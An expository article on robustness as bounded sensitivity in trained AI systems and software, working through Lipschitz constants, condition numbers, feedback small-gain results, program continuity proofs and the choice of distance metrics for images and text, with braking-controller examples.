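# Robustness as bounded sensitivity: small input changes and bounded output changes in trained AI systems

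## What does it mean for a small input change to have a bounded effect?

A system is robust, in one common sense of the word, when a small change in its input can change its output only by a limited amount. This property, also called bounded sensitivity, can apply to anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a thermostat or a bridge under load. It can also apply to trained AI systems, such as image classifiers, language models and learned vehicle controllers. The behaviour of these programs comes mostly from numbers that an optimisation procedure adjusted to fit example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Small accidental differences in their inputs are unavoidable. For example, a range sensor may read 20.1 metres when the true distance is 19.9, or two people may type the same question with different punctuation.

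### The system as a function

The definition treats the system as a function f that assigns one output f(x) in Z to each input x in X, where X is the set of possible inputs and Z is the set of possible outputs. It does not refer to the network's architecture, parameters or training data. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) models classifiers this way. Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) makes the same distinction between a model's internal parameters and the behaviour that an outside observer can see, and adds that a statement about the behaviour implies nothing about what the model "believes".

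The same black-box definition covers a ten-line program and a network with billions of parameters. But a black-box finding does not explain the behavior it describes. An observer may learn that the output jumps at a certain input and still not know why, or where else it jumps.

Treating a system as a function from inputs to outputs assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which may not hold for systems with randomness or memory. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) therefore ask separately how consistent a system's response is when an input is repeated. They point out that language models and image generators randomise their outputs on purpose, and that in systems with an internal state, earlier inputs may influence later outputs. Both kinds of system can still be described as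 functions if the output is defined as the probability distribution over possible responses and the input as the whole history of what the system has received. Such a function is harder to observe, because a single query to a randomised system yields only one sample from the distribution.

### Distances and tolerances

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. A distance, or metric, is a rule that gives a number for how far apart two things are. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, list the usual requirements: the number is never negative, it is zero exactly when the two things are the same, it does not depend on their order, and going through a third thing is never shorter than going directly. For readings in metres, the absolute difference works. For photographs or sentences, there are many possible metrics, and the choice matters.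 Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, warn that even in control theory the notion of input-output stability depends on how one measures the inputs and outputs.

Two numbers complete the definition. The input tolerance ε is the largest input distance that still counts as a small change. The output tolerance δ is the largest output distance that is acceptable after a small change. Gupta and colleagues state the condition for a pair of inputs x and x′:

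if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ

Here d is the distance between inputs and D is the distance between outputs. The bound on inputs is ε and the bound on outputs is δ, the reverse of the usual convention in calculus textbooks. If two inputs are further apart than ε, the condition holds automatically. The condition can be required only for pairs that include one chosen input, or more strictly for every pair. The controllers discussed below must satisfy it for every pair.

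A braking controller might read the distance to the car ahead and return a command between 0% and 100% of full force. If two readings of the same gap can differ by half a metre, and a difference of 5 percentage points in the command is harmless, then ε = 0.5 m and δ = 5. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly describe a robust embedded controller as one in which sensor uncertainty does not cause abrupt changes in decisions.

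Controller A commands full braking at 0 m and reduces it by 2 points per metre, reaching zero at 50 m. Two readings half a metre apart give commands 1 point apart, which is within the 5-point tolerance, so A passes.

Controller B commands 80% at any distance under 20 m and 20% from 20 m on. Most pairs of nearby readings get the same command, such as 80% at both 10 m and 10.4 m. But 19.9 m and 20.1 m are only 0.2 m apart, and their commands differ by 60 percentage points. B fails because of this pair, since the bound must hold for every pair of nearby readings.

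Controller C replaces the jump with a very steep ramp. Its output stays at 80% up to 19.95 m, falls in a straight line to 20% at 20.05 m, and stays there. Its graph has no gap, but it fails at the same pair of readings as B, by the same 60 points.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

C is continuous and B is not, which matters a good deal in mathematics but hardly matters to the people in the car. A function f is continuous at an input x if for every δ greater than zero there is some ε greater than zero such that all inputs within ε of x have outputs within δ of f(x).

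Continuity is a weak guarantee because whoever checks it chooses δ first and can then make ε as small as necessary. For C and a δ of 5 points, an ε of about 8 millimetres is small enough. An engineer can't choose ε, because the sensor has already fixed it at half a metre.

Continuity alone gives no numerical bound. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate this with the exponential function eˣ, which is continuous everywhere but hugely amplifies input errors: raising x from 10 to 10.1 adds more than 2,300 to the result. They still accept continuity as a weak form of robustness. The earlier *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) was stricter and called eˣ continuous but not robust.

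Continuity guarantees even less for digital inputs. As the 2012 article notes, the only arbitrarily small change to an integer is no change at all, so every program is continuous in its integer inputs. If B reads its distance in whole centimetres, it becomes continuous, even though its command still drops 60 points between 1,999 and 2,000. Pixel values in digital photographs are usually integers too, and so are the codes that represent a language model's input text.

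Lipschitz continuity supplies the missing number. A function is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′)

The smallest K that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, describe it as a slope, since the output changes at most linearly with the input. They also show that the inequality can use different distances for the input and output, and that these distances need not satisfy all the usual axioms. In the braking example, the constant is 2 percentage points per metre for A and 600 for C. B has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps 60 points across arbitrarily small input gaps, so no finite K works.

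If two inputs to a K-Lipschitz function are within ε of each other, their outputs are within Kε, so the function satisfies the (ε, Kε) condition for every ε. Any braking controller with a constant of 10 points per metre or less therefore satisfies the condition for 0.5 metres and 5 points, since 10 × 0.5 = 5. A K-Lipschitz function is also continuous, because keeping two inputs within δ/K of each other keeps their outputs within δ, for any δ.

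Campion and colleagues note that when one Lipschitz function feeds into another, the product of their constants bounds the sensitivity of the combination. For example, if A receives its distance estimate from a camera system, and that estimate changes by at most 0.1 m per unit of image brightness, then the braking command changes by at most 0.2 points per unit of brightness.

The converse implications do not hold. Suppose an engineer rounds A's commands down to the nearest multiple of 4. The graph becomes a staircase with a 4-point step every 2 metres, so it is discontinuous and has no Lipschitz constant. Yet two readings half a metre apart have at most one step between them, so the command changes by at most 4 points and the (ε, δ) condition holds. The condition allows jumps as long as those within a distance of ε do not add up to more than δ.

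| Controller | Continuous? | Lipschitz constant (points per metre) | Largest change within 0.5 m | Passes with δ = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady slope | yes | 2 | 1 point | yes |
| A, rounded to multiples of 4 | no | none | 4 points | yes |
| B, jump at 20 m | no | none | 60 points | no |
| C, steep ramp | yes | 600 | 60 points | no |

Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, argue that a definition of robustness should allow harmless jumps in the output. Their example is a program that inverts an increasing function by stepping forward in increments of a chosen size e until it reaches the target. Its answer is never off by more than e, but the answer jumps as the input changes, so the program has no Lipschitz constant. It would be odd to call the program unreliable for that reason.

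Rounding inside the computer has a similar effect. Division by 16 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/16 on exact numbers. If the machine rounds every result down to a multiple of 2⁻³², two inputs 2⁻³² apart can give outputs that are also 2⁻³² apart. The constant then rises sixteenfold, to 1, although no user would notice the change.

Gazeau and colleagues respond by adding a constant c to the Lipschitz bound. For inputs that are close enough together, the output distance must be at most K times the input distance, plus c. The rounded version of A satisfies this with K = 2 and c = 4, so for inputs half a metre apart, the bound on the output distance is 5 points.

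### Stable and wrong, correct and unstable

None of these conditions requires the output to be right. A controller that commands 30% at every distance has a Lipschitz constant of zero and satisfies the condition for every ε and δ, but it will eventually hit the car ahead. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat this kind of robustness as trivial, because changing one quantity cannot affect the other. They think analysing a model's robustness makes sense only once the model does reasonably well on ordinary data.

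Correctness does not guarantee stability either. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that a program may give the correct output on each individual input, yet a little noise in the input may still change its output radically. For example, a badly drafted regulation might require exactly 80% braking below 20 m and exactly 20% at 20 m or more. B would comply perfectly, but no controller could satisfy both that regulation and the 5-point tolerance, because the regulation itself requires the jump.

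Larwood and colleagues give a simpler case, a light that is green when some quantity is above 50% and red otherwise. Small fluctuations around 50% flip it back and forth. They suggest fixing this with hysteresis, which uses two thresholds, so that the light turns red at, say, 48% and green again only at 52%. This stops the flicker by adding memory, but the jump is still there if the whole history counts as the input. If two histories start with a green light and differ only in whether the quantity bottomed out at 48.1% or 47.9%, the first ends on green and the second on red.

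### Other properties called robustness

"Robustness" has many other uses. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists eight concepts from that field alone, including robustness to missing data and to mislabelled training examples.

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish such uses by requiring a claim of robustness to specify four things. The target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what changes, the domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. Without all four, the question "is it robust?" has no definite answer. For the braking controller, the target is the command, the modifier is the measured distance, the domain is every shift of up to 0.5 m, and the tolerance is 5 points.

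Official vocabulary does not help much. A draft standard on neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no model can meet this definition. Freiesleben and Grote argue that an unlimited domain makes little sense because any given model will do badly on some data. The draft uses a separate term, stability, for output that does not change under specified changes to the input. This is close to the (ε, δ) condition with δ set to zero. The draft also recognises the looser expectation that the output may change within a limit.

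One of the older uses of "robustness" concerns invalid inputs. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* defines it as the ability to function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A broken range sensor might return −3 m, or nothing at all, and a controller robust in this sense would raise an alarm or fall back on a safe command. This definition doesn't depend on how far apart two valid readings are. Controller A passes the test with ε = 0.5 m but might still halt with an error at the first missing reading.

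In machine learning, "robustness" often means that a model stays accurate when the data change. The target (what should stay stable) is then the model's average performance, and the modifier (what changes) is the population of inputs it receives. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for grading diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

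Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual outputs change. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly both before and after a slight change in lighting. The change may still have altered 200 labels, making 100 correct ones wrong and 100 wrong ones correct.

A model can also become less accurate while small input changes still have small effects on its output. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms, using data from 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough and loss of smell were less common signs of it. Such a model could become less accurate because the link between the symptoms and the disease had changed, even if it still gave the same answer for the same symptoms and nearly the same answer for nearly the same symptoms.

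## Why can most engineers assume the property, and does software have it?

Engineers who design beams, pumps or amplifiers seldom check an (ε, δ) condition explicitly. They assume that a slightly heavier load bends a beam only slightly further. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas defended this habit and argued that programmers cannot share it. He had just resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and had submitted eight short essays on why its software would not be trustworthy. Parnas begins the paper by asking why software in general is less reliable than the products of older engineering disciplines.

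### Parnas's argument

Parnas divides engineering products into analog, discrete and hybrid systems. The parts of an analog system, such as springs and water valves, have infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe their behaviour. Parnas writes that such a system can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. He holds that engineers can make these systems reliable by analysing the equations and then testing that every component stays within its normal operating range.

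Each part of a discrete system has a finite number of stable states, like a switch that is either on or off. Continuous mathematics doesn't apply to these systems, but before digital computers they had few enough states that engineers could test them all. A panel with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, and a technician who spends ten seconds on each can finish in under three hours. Hybrid systems have both continuous and discrete parts. For example, a circuit may contain a few diodes, whose equations have discontinuities. The engineer then lists the possible combinations of diode states and uses continuous mathematics within each.

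Digital computers have far more states than any earlier discrete system. Parnas argues that their hardware is still reliable because manufacturers build it from many copies of very small subsystems and can test each subsystem exhaustively. Design errors occur in hardware, but usually in the parts that don't repeat.

Software is neither continuous nor repetitive, and it has too many states to test them all. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing every one at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Parnas called this a fundamental difference from other engineering products and did not expect better technology to remove it.

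Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyse each one completely, but interactions among the modules still cause surprises. Mathematical logic can deal with discontinuous functions, but in 1985 the logical expressions for a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

### Continuous but far too sensitive

Parnas moves too quickly from "continuous" to "correspondingly small". The steep braking controller C was continuous and still changed its command by 60 points over a few centimetres. A pair of school equations can behave even worse:

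x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower one leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so y = 1 and x = 1. If the last number changes from 2.0001 to 2.0002, the subtraction leaves 0.0001y = 0.0002, and the solution moves to x = 0, y = 2. Both unknowns have changed by 1, which is 10,000 times the change in the input, yet x and y still depend continuously on the numbers on the right.

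The reason is clear from a graph in which each equation is a line and the solution is where the lines cross. *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis* compares two such graphs. If the lines cross at a wide angle, shifting or tilting one of them slightly moves the crossing point slightly. If they are almost parallel, as here, the same small change moves it a long way.

Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with a condition number. The handout *Condition Numbers* distinguishes an absolute version, which compares the change in the solution with the change in the input, from a relative version, which compares the two as fractions of their original sizes. For a system Ax = b, where the matrix A holds the coefficients and b the numbers on the right, the usual relative condition number is

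κ = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the same for the inverse matrix, which turns b into the solution. If only b changes, the relative change in the solution is at most κ times the relative change in b.

If we measure the size of a pair of numbers by the larger of the two, ignoring signs, then A in the example stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2.0001 and A⁻¹ by at most 20,001, so κ is about 40,000. An error of 0.005% in b can change the solution by 200%. This worst case occurs when the upper number in b rises by 0.0001 and the lower one falls by 0.0001, which moves the solution from (1, 1) to (3.0001, −1). The factor 20,001 is also the Lipschitz constant of the function that takes b to the solution.

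*Condition Numbers* puts all problems on one scale, with constant functions at one end and evaluating a function at a discontinuity, which is infinitely ill-conditioned, at the other. Continuity rules out only the infinitely ill-conditioned end. If an engineer can measure b only to within 0.0001, these two equations are about as useless as a function with a jump.

Physical objects can be this sensitive too. An empty drinks can hardly changes shape when someone presses down on it, until the load reaches a certain point and the can suddenly crumples. Engineers call this buckling. NASA's 1960s design guide *Buckling Of Thin Walled Circular Cylinders* calls a structure unstable when a tiny increase in load, or another small disturbance, makes it move to a different kind of equilibrium.

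Rocket bodies are thin-walled cylinders, and small deviations from a perfect shape can greatly reduce the load at which they buckle. Calculations for a perfect cylinder therefore overestimate the load a real one can carry. Designers multiply the calculated load by a "knockdown factor" based on tests of real cylinders. If the calculation gives 1,000 kilonewtons and the factor is 0.5, they design for 500. The guide's newer edition, NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders*, draws on a project devoted to these factors.

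The designers of such a cylinder find out where small causes can have large effects and keep the structure well away from that region. Parnas's condition that components stay within their normal operating range covers this practice, and it does more than continuity to justify the engineers' assumption.

Restricting a function to an operating range can also give it a numerical bound that it lacks in general. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. This function has no Lipschitz constant over all speeds, because its slope keeps growing. But up to 30 metres per second, the slope is never more than 6, so misjudging the speed by 0.5 metres per second changes the stopping distance by at most 3 metres. Chaudhuri and colleagues included the same restriction in their 2011 definition of a robust program, noting that many realistic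 programs are robust only within certain regions of their input.

Most engineers can assume bounded sensitivity because they, or the people who wrote their design rules, have checked for it within a stated range. Continuous mathematics makes this check practical, since one bound on the slope covers infinitely many inputs.

### Gain and feedback

The checking is harder when a system's output feeds back into its input. A thermostat, for example, responds to a temperature that its own heater has changed, so an error can go round the loop and grow. Control theory studies such feedback systems. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace this part of control theory to H.S. Black's electronic feedback amplifier of 1927 and to the design tools that H. Nyquist and H.W. Bode later developed, all at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Informally, they call a system stable if small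 input signals produce correspondingly small output signals. They say the theory's strength is that it can predict how the loop will behave from only rough information about the components.

The information in question is each component's gain. Inputs and outputs here are whole signals, which vary over time, so their size needs a definition. A common choice for a signal u is

‖u‖ = √(∫ u(t)² dt)

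which engineers associate with the signal's energy. A lecture from Lund University, *Input–output stability*, defines the gain of a system S as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖, over all input signals u. A component that triples every signal has a gain of 3. If a linear component amplifies some frequencies more than others, its gain is the amplification at the worst frequency.

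When one component feeds another, the gain of the chain is at most the product of the two components' gains, as with Lipschitz constants.

Now close the chain into a loop. An amplifier with a gain of 2 drives a loudspeaker, and the room returns at most 0.4 of the loudspeaker's signal to the microphone. Call the outside noise at the microphone d and the total signal there e. The signal e consists of d plus whatever has gone round the loop, and one trip round multiplies its size by at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Therefore

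‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + 0.8‖e‖

and so ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − 0.8) = 5‖d‖. The amplifier at most doubles this, which makes its output at most 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 times the size of the disturbance. (A full proof applies the inequality to the signals up to some finite time, to make sure that ‖e‖ is finite, and then lets that time grow.)

This is an instance of the small-gain theorem. If both components of a loop have finite gain and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop has finite gain too. Teel and colleagues add that the loop must be well defined, meaning that the equations for its signals have a solution for every disturbance.

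The bound grows quickly as the product approaches 1. If someone moves the microphone and the room returns 0.49 of the signal instead of 0.4, the bound rises from 10 to 2 / (1 − 0.98) = 100. At 0.6 the product is 1.2, so the theorem gives no bound and the loudspeaker may start to howl.

A loop that fails the small-gain condition may still be stable, because the theorem is conservative. The *Input–output stability* lecture takes a component with gain 2 and feeds its output back, multiplied by a constant K and subtracted from the input. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for K below 0.5. Nyquist's criterion, which also accounts for the timing of the returning signal, shows that this loop is stable for every K ≥ 0. Gain doesn't indicate whether the returning signal reinforces the disturbance or opposes it, so the theorem has to allow for the worse case.

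Plain gain is also not enough to show robustness, because it compares the size of one output with the size of its input, while the (ε, δ) condition compares the outputs for two nearby inputs. Suppose a valve control outputs zero for any signal below 1 volt and reproduces larger signals exactly. Its gain is 1, since its output is never larger than its input. But its output jumps by about 1 volt when the input rises from 0.999 to 1.001 volts.

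*Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (Chen, Khong and Sepulchre, 2025) therefore distinguishes gain from incremental gain, which is the largest possible ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between their inputs. Incremental gain is another name for the Lipschitz constant. The valve control has no finite incremental gain. For linear systems the two gains are equal, because the difference between two outputs is the output the system would give for the difference between their inputs.

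Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, looked for conditions on the separate components that would guarantee that the whole loop is bounded and continuous. According to Chen and colleagues, Zames regarded the incremental version as the more proper definition of stability for nonlinear systems and proved a small-gain theorem for it. The algebra is the same as before, with differences between signals in place of signals. If the amplifier and the room have incremental gains of 2 and 0.4, two disturbances that differ by 0.1 produce outputs that differ by at most 1.

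### Which programs are continuous?

Parnas held that this mathematics does not apply to software. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote their 2012 article partly in reply. They agree that programs can violate continuity, and attribute this mainly to instructions of the form "if this holds, do one thing, otherwise do another", which physical systems typically lack. A tiny change in input can send the program down a different branch. But they argue that some programs with branches are still continuous.

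Sorting is their main example. Every classic sorting algorithm is full of comparisons and branches, yet sorting is 1-Lipschitz when the distance between two lists of the same length is the largest difference between corresponding entries. This means that if no entry of the original list changes by more than some amount, no entry of the sorted list does either. For example, if (3, 4) becomes (4, 3.2), the two items swap order, but the sorted list only changes from (3, 4) to (3.2, 4).

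A program that finds the shortest route through a road network has two outputs, the route and its length, and only the length has bounded sensitivity. If the network has N roads and the length of each changes by at most 1 km, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N km, since no shortest route uses a road twice. The length is therefore N-Lipschitz. The route, however, can change completely after a small delay. Suppose the fastest route takes 30 minutes and another, which shares no roads with it, takes 31. A two-minute delay on the first raises the best time by only one minute, but the program switches to the second. Whether the program is robust therefore depends on whether the user cares about the length of the trip or the roads taken.

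In the knapsack problem, a program must choose items that fit within a budget and have the greatest total value. How sensitive the best total is depends on which input changes. If the value of each of N items changes by at most 1, the best total changes by at most N. But if the only item costs €100 and is worth €900 to the buyer, cutting the budget from €100 to €99.99 reduces the best total from €900 to zero. Any algorithm that always finds the best total will have this jump, because it is a property of the problem.

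Chaudhuri and colleagues also developed a method for proving continuity from a program's text. Its central rule concerns "if" statements. An "if" statement is continuous if both branches are continuous and they give the same result wherever a tiny change of input could switch the program from one to the other. Their example is

if x > 2 then x/2, else −5x + 11

The switch happens at x = 2, where both branches give 1, so the program is continuous. The branches have slopes ½ and −5, which makes the program 5-Lipschitz. If the last number were 12 instead of 11, the branches would give 1 and 2 at the switch, and the output would jump. The output of braking controller B jumps in the same way, since its branches give 80% and 20% at 20 metres.

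Loops need further rules. If a loop's instructions are continuous, each pass through them turns a tiny change into another tiny change. But the change might make the loop stop earlier or later, so the method checks that any extra passes would leave the result unchanged. After establishing continuity, it looks for a bound K on the slope along each possible route through the instructions. A continuous program with such a bound is K-Lipschitz.

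Of the 13 algorithms tested, the method proved 11 continuous, including several for sorting and for shortest paths. It could not prove Quick Sort continuous, even though every correct sorting program is. For nine of the 11, it also found the best Lipschitz constant. Its bound for Floyd–Warshall, a shortest-path algorithm, was exponential in N³ and useless in practice. People sometimes had to supply facts about complicated loops.

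The authors had picked the 13 algorithms because they were continuous, so the experiment tested the proof method, not how common continuity is. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary published with the article, makes the broader claim that "programmers naturally strive toward continuity", and uses it to explain why testing a program at a few values works as well as it does. That may well be true of a square-root function, but the commentary gives no figures for software in general.

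Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems "are rarely continuous", and recommend using their method to find the modules that are. A single threshold applied after a continuous module is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a lender's program sorts 1,000 applicants by credit score and approves the top 100. The sorted list is a 1-Lipschitz function of the scores, but a tenth of a point can decide whether the applicant in 101st place gets a loan.

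Their reply therefore corrects Parnas about many components but largely does not refute his conclusion about whole systems. Most neural networks do not fit his description of software because they compute continuous functions of their numerical inputs, but small changes in those inputs can still cause large changes in the output.

### Systems that keep running

Sorting programs finish and return a result, but the software in a vehicle or a power station keeps running, so an error at one moment may affect everything it does afterwards. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) proposes a definition of robustness for such combinations of computers and physical equipment, called input-output dynamical stability. It requires that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effects of a passing disturbance fade.

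A vehicle that tracks its position shows why the second requirement matters. It counts wheel rotations and adds up the distance, so if it miscounts by 1 metre, its estimate stays 1 metre out for the rest of the journey. If x is the current error, x⁺ is the error one step later and u is the new miscount, then x⁺ = x + u. If a satellite receiver lets the vehicle remove 40% of its existing error at every step, the rule becomes x⁺ = 0.6x + u. Rungger and Tabuada use this equation as an example, but give it no physical interpretation.

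The table shows the error in metres after a single miscount of 1 metre, and after a miscount of 1 metre at every step.

| Step | No correction, one miscount | No correction, constant miscounts | 40% correction, one miscount | 40% correction, constant miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 2.48 |

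Without correction, the error from a single miscount never fades, and errors from constant miscounts add up without limit. Correction soon makes the single error negligible and keeps the total error from constant miscounts to at most 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 metres.

To state this in general, the designer chooses two costs. The input cost I measures the size of a disturbance and is zero when there is none. The output cost O measures how far the system has departed from its desired behaviour. The system is stable in Rungger and Tabuada's sense if, at every time t,

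O(t) ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(I(t′)), t − t′) over all times t′ up to t

In this formula, the function γ converts the size of a disturbance into a limit on its immediate effect, with γ(0) = 0. The function μ shrinks that limit towards zero as the time since the disturbance, t − t′, increases. If every disturbance has a cost of at most c, the output cost never exceeds γ(c). If the disturbances stop, the bound on the output cost falls towards zero.

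For the vehicle with satellite correction, the inequality holds if γ multiplies the size of a miscount by 5 and μ multiplies the result by 0.8 for every step that has passed. These limits are larger than the errors in the table, but they hold for every sequence of miscounts.

The inequality compares a disturbed system with its desired behaviour rather than comparing any two runs. In this respect it resembles plain gain more than incremental gain. It still limits how far two runs can differ. If O is the distance from a single desired output and neither run has a disturbance above c, both outputs are within γ(c) of the desired one and therefore within 2γ(c) of each other.

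This approach suits software better than continuity does. Every function of whole numbers is trivially continuous, but a designer can still count a lost message as a disturbance of size 1 and ask how long its effects last. A designer can also separate disturbances from commands. Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of sequential circuits*, note that control theorists commonly do this and study robustness only with respect to disturbances. A lift should go to a different floor when a passenger presses a different button, however close together the buttons are, but electrical noise on the wire should not change its destination.

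*Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* applies the same two requirements to programs that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. If finite-state machines describe the program and its costs, a computer can check robustness in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's size. If the program fails this check, a similar procedure can construct a controller that makes it robust. But the description grows with the number of states, which was Parnas's worry, and a program with only 64 bits of memory can have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

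Rungger and Tabuada avoid this problem for some systems by analysing a much smaller model and proving that its robustness carries over to the real system. In their example, x should stay between −1 and 1. The model replaces the infinitely many possible values of x with just five, spaced 0.4 apart. The proof works because the rule x⁺ = 0.6x + u shrinks old errors, including those introduced by the coarse model. This approach adds 0.5 to the bound on how far x can stray outside its range.

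## What counts as a small input change and a tolerable output change?

The braking controllers' inputs were measured in metres and their outputs in percentage points. Photographs and sentences have no such ready-made unit, so the (ε, δ) condition excludes no system until someone chooses how to measure the distance between them. One legitimate metric sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1. Under that metric, with ε = 0.5, no two different inputs count as close, so every system passes, including controller B with its 60-point jump.

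In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, also treat metrics as "choices of the analyst" rather than facts about the world, though a sensible choice should still correspond to something real. They think a good metric for inputs with many dimensions is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to design.

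### Norms

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Software usually rescales these values, which are integers from 0 to 255, to lie between 0 and 1. If r is the list of differences between two pictures, the two most common measures of its size are

maximum norm: ‖r‖∞ = the largest |rᵢ|

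Euclidean norm: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move that far, the Euclidean length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

A larger picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 4/255, half as much as before, the Euclidean length of the whole change is about 6.1, three and a half times the earlier length. The length grows because changing n values by ε each gives a length of ε√n.

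The two norms also allow different kinds of change. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which has a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73. A Euclidean limit of 1.74 therefore permits either a faint haze over the whole small picture or one completely changed pixel, while a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 permits only the haze. In the larger picture, a Euclidean limit of 6.1 is enough to turn twelve pixels from black to white.

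A Lipschitz constant means little unless its norm is stated. Suppose a classifier's score changes by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance. The score may then change by up to about 55 per unit of maximum-norm distance for a 32×32 RGB image, and by up to about 388 for a 224×224 one.

Neither norm measures what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. When they added random noise of the same length instead, the picture still showed a goldfinch. A change can also be large in both norms and leave the picture looking the same. For example, shifting a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount.

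### Physical changes and learned distances

One alternative is to measure the input change in the physical world, for example as a 2-degree turn of the camera or a 10% increase in light. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, recommend this for self-driving vehicles, varying the three-dimensional scene around the vehicle, including the positions and characteristics of other road users. An engineer might move a parked car by half a metre in a simulator and compare the vehicle's responses.

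These changes have meaningful units, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that norm limits cannot model them. But the analyst has to list them in advance, and a classifier that is stable under rotation may still fail in fog. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that rotations and shifts have simple formulas, while changes in weather or facial features do not. The analyst must also decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as a 10% change in brightness. Sensor noise often has no strict upper limit, so someone has to decide which amounts are too unlikely to matter.

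A trained network can supply a more general distance. It converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. DreamSim, one such distance, combines the embeddings of three networks and is tuned on people's judgements about which of two pictures looked more like a third.

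Learned distances agree with human judgement better than pixel norms do, but they make the measurement depend on a second trained model, which may itself be oversensitive. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a picture can be altered in ways people cannot see, yet DreamSim, a learned distance, rates the altered picture as far from the original as a picture of something else. The paper's replacement uses a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a change to one picture can alter its distance from another by at most the Euclidean length of the change. That bound relies on the pixel norm that the learned distance was meant to improve on.

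Yang and colleagues use a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. They take a photograph of gyoza dumplings and rotate its embedding towards the phrase "a photo of triangular gyoza". The label stays "gyoza" until the rotation reaches 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact, but it assumes that cosine similarity to a phrase measures how strongly a picture has the property described. It also does not directly show how many pixels, or which ones, would have to change.

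### Distances between texts

For text, the simplest measure of an input change is edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its weakness with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer" to "winter" takes four edits and changes the line's meaning. A garbled version with "5umm3r's" for "summer's" and worse damage to "compare" is nine edits away, but most readers would still understand it.

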